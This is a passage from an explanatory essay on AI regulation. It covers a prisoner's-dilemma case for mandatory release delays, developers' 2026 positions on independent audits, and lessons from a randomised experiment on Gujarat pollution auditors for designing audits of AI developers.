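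The probability of detection is harder to change. It may be very low when a compute figure is wrong by less than a factor of two, because honest estimates differ by that much. Better verification and larger fines can substitute for each other up to a point, but a fine can't be so large that it bankrupts every company that makes an honest mistake, and a court won't impose one without good evidence.

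### Why a developer might want a mandate

So far, Marlow has seemed to benefit from weak rules. It may also want strict ones, provided that its rivals have to follow them.

Suppose Marlow and one rival are each about to release a model. Either could delay its release by three months for extra safety work, which would cost it $50 million. If only one delays, it also loses $200 million of business to the other. An accident would hurt both companies, whichever one caused it. The expected cost of an accident to each company is $100 million if neither delays, $50 million if one does, and nothing if both do.

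| | Rival delays | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Marlow delays | Each loses $50 million | Marlow loses $300 million, rival gains $150 million |
| Marlow releases now | Marlow gains $150 million, rival loses $300 million | Each loses $100 million |

Whatever the rival does, Marlow does better by releasing now, and the same is true of the rival. They therefore both release and lose $100 million each, although both would lose only half as much if they delayed. (Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.)

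A promise to delay doesn't help if neither company believes the other. With attestation, Marlow could offer to wait as long as its rival proved it was waiting too. The proof would have to arrive quickly, because an annual audit would reveal a broken three-month promise long after the customers had left. Dean and Larsen's fortnightly compute reports would work much better. A mandate would add a penalty for cheating and cover companies that refused to join. It would also reduce the legal risk for the two companies, because competitors who privately agree to hold back products may be breaking antitrust law.

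Some developers have asked for rules of this sort. In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules and backed the part of the FRONTIER Act under which an independent organisation would judge whether a developer's safety protocols are good enough. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that this was the first time the company had supported a federal requirement for outside assessment, though it did not endorse the whole bill.

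The same month, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match that commitment, according to the Indian news agency ANI. The proposal was the first step in Amodei's plan for developers, and eventually governments, to slow AI development together. The logic is the same as in the table, since neither company wants to slow down alone.

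An opinion article in The Brussels Times is more suspicious. It accepts that the safety concerns are real but points out that American developers face much cheaper Chinese competitors. DeepSeek charges $0.14 per million input tokens for one of its models, while OpenAI charges $5 for GPT-5.5. Over the past year, American models' share of the text passing through OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many companies' models, fell from about 70% to 30%. A slowdown that also bound China would preserve the American lead, and Amodei paired his proposal with tighter export controls. China's foreign ministry dismissed the proposal as fearmongering. Meta's and Nvidia's chief executives also resisted it, and the article attributes the division among American companies partly to commercial interests.

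A company's self-interest is a reason to examine the terms of a rule it proposes, but the rule can still be a good one. Card networks wanted chip cards partly to protect their own business, and counterfeit fraud still fell. A rule is more convincing if it could hurt the company that asks for it, for example by giving evaluators the right to publish unfavourable findings. By that standard, the embedded-evaluator pledges have some value, although a company can withdraw a pledge more easily than Congress can repeal a law. OpenAI supports an outside judgement of safety protocols, which would not in itself prove how much compute the company had used.

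Joseph Miller, founder of the campaign group PauseAI UK, told CBS News that developers probably won't take strong enough measures unless government steps in. The same conclusion follows from the table without assuming bad faith, because even a developer that wants to delay has a reason not to be the first to do so.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Most proposals for outside checks rely on auditors, who have a reason to please any client that can dismiss them. Anderson noticed the same problem in security testing in 2001, when sellers were paying commercial laboratories to run tests that the party relying on the product used to run.

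A large experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a remedy. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution had been required to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules limited each audit team to 15 factories a year and each audit firm to three years with the same client, and an auditor could lose its licence for inaccurate reports. Yet some audits sold for $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors had evidently not taken them.

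Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for two years. They took all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and put half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
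2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports matched the engineers' measurements.

The other factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Towards the end, engineers repeated measurements at a sample of these factories too, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

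Under the old system, 29% of the audit readings wrongly showed a factory to be within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, presumably because a wide margin would have looked suspicious. Under the new rules, false passes fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. A change in the auditors' character doesn't explain the drop, because firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully where the new rules applied.

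The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely factories differ). Most of the drop came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the greatest risk from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, and the repeat measurements alone might have made auditors report honestly. Evidence from the second year suggests that the accuracy bonus had a separate effect. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

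Allowing for those limits, the FRONTIER Act's plan looks worryingly like the old Gujarat system. Developers would choose and pay their auditors under rules against conflicts of interest, and Gujarat had rules too. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to assign the audits, which is closer to the new Gujarat system. Every covered developer could pay a fee into a fund for AI audits, and an agency could then pick the auditor.

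Some of the design would need to change for an industry with so few companies. If each audit has a 20% chance of a repeat check, an auditor with 15 clients has about a 96% chance of facing at least one check a year, but an auditor with two clients has only a 36% chance. With perhaps a dozen developers to cover, a regulator could have a second team repeat part of every audit. It could also look for a cluster of reports just below the threshold, like the readings just below the Gujarat limit. If many developers reported between 8×10^24 and 10^25 FLOP and few reported slightly more, the regulator would have reason to examine their figures more closely, although some may have deliberately kept their training runs below the threshold.

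Independence is also harder to protect when people move between companies, research institutes and government. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues on California's law discloses such moves. One of its authors now works at Anthropic, another works at the California office that receives companies' risk summaries, and one of its advisers is at OpenAI. None of this suggests that they wrote anything they didn't believe. But an auditor who hopes to work for Marlow next year has a reason to be lenient, even if a central fund pays the fee. A regulator might therefore require a waiting period before auditors can join a company they have examined. That would reduce the already small supply of auditors, and the fund would have to pay them enough to accept the restriction.
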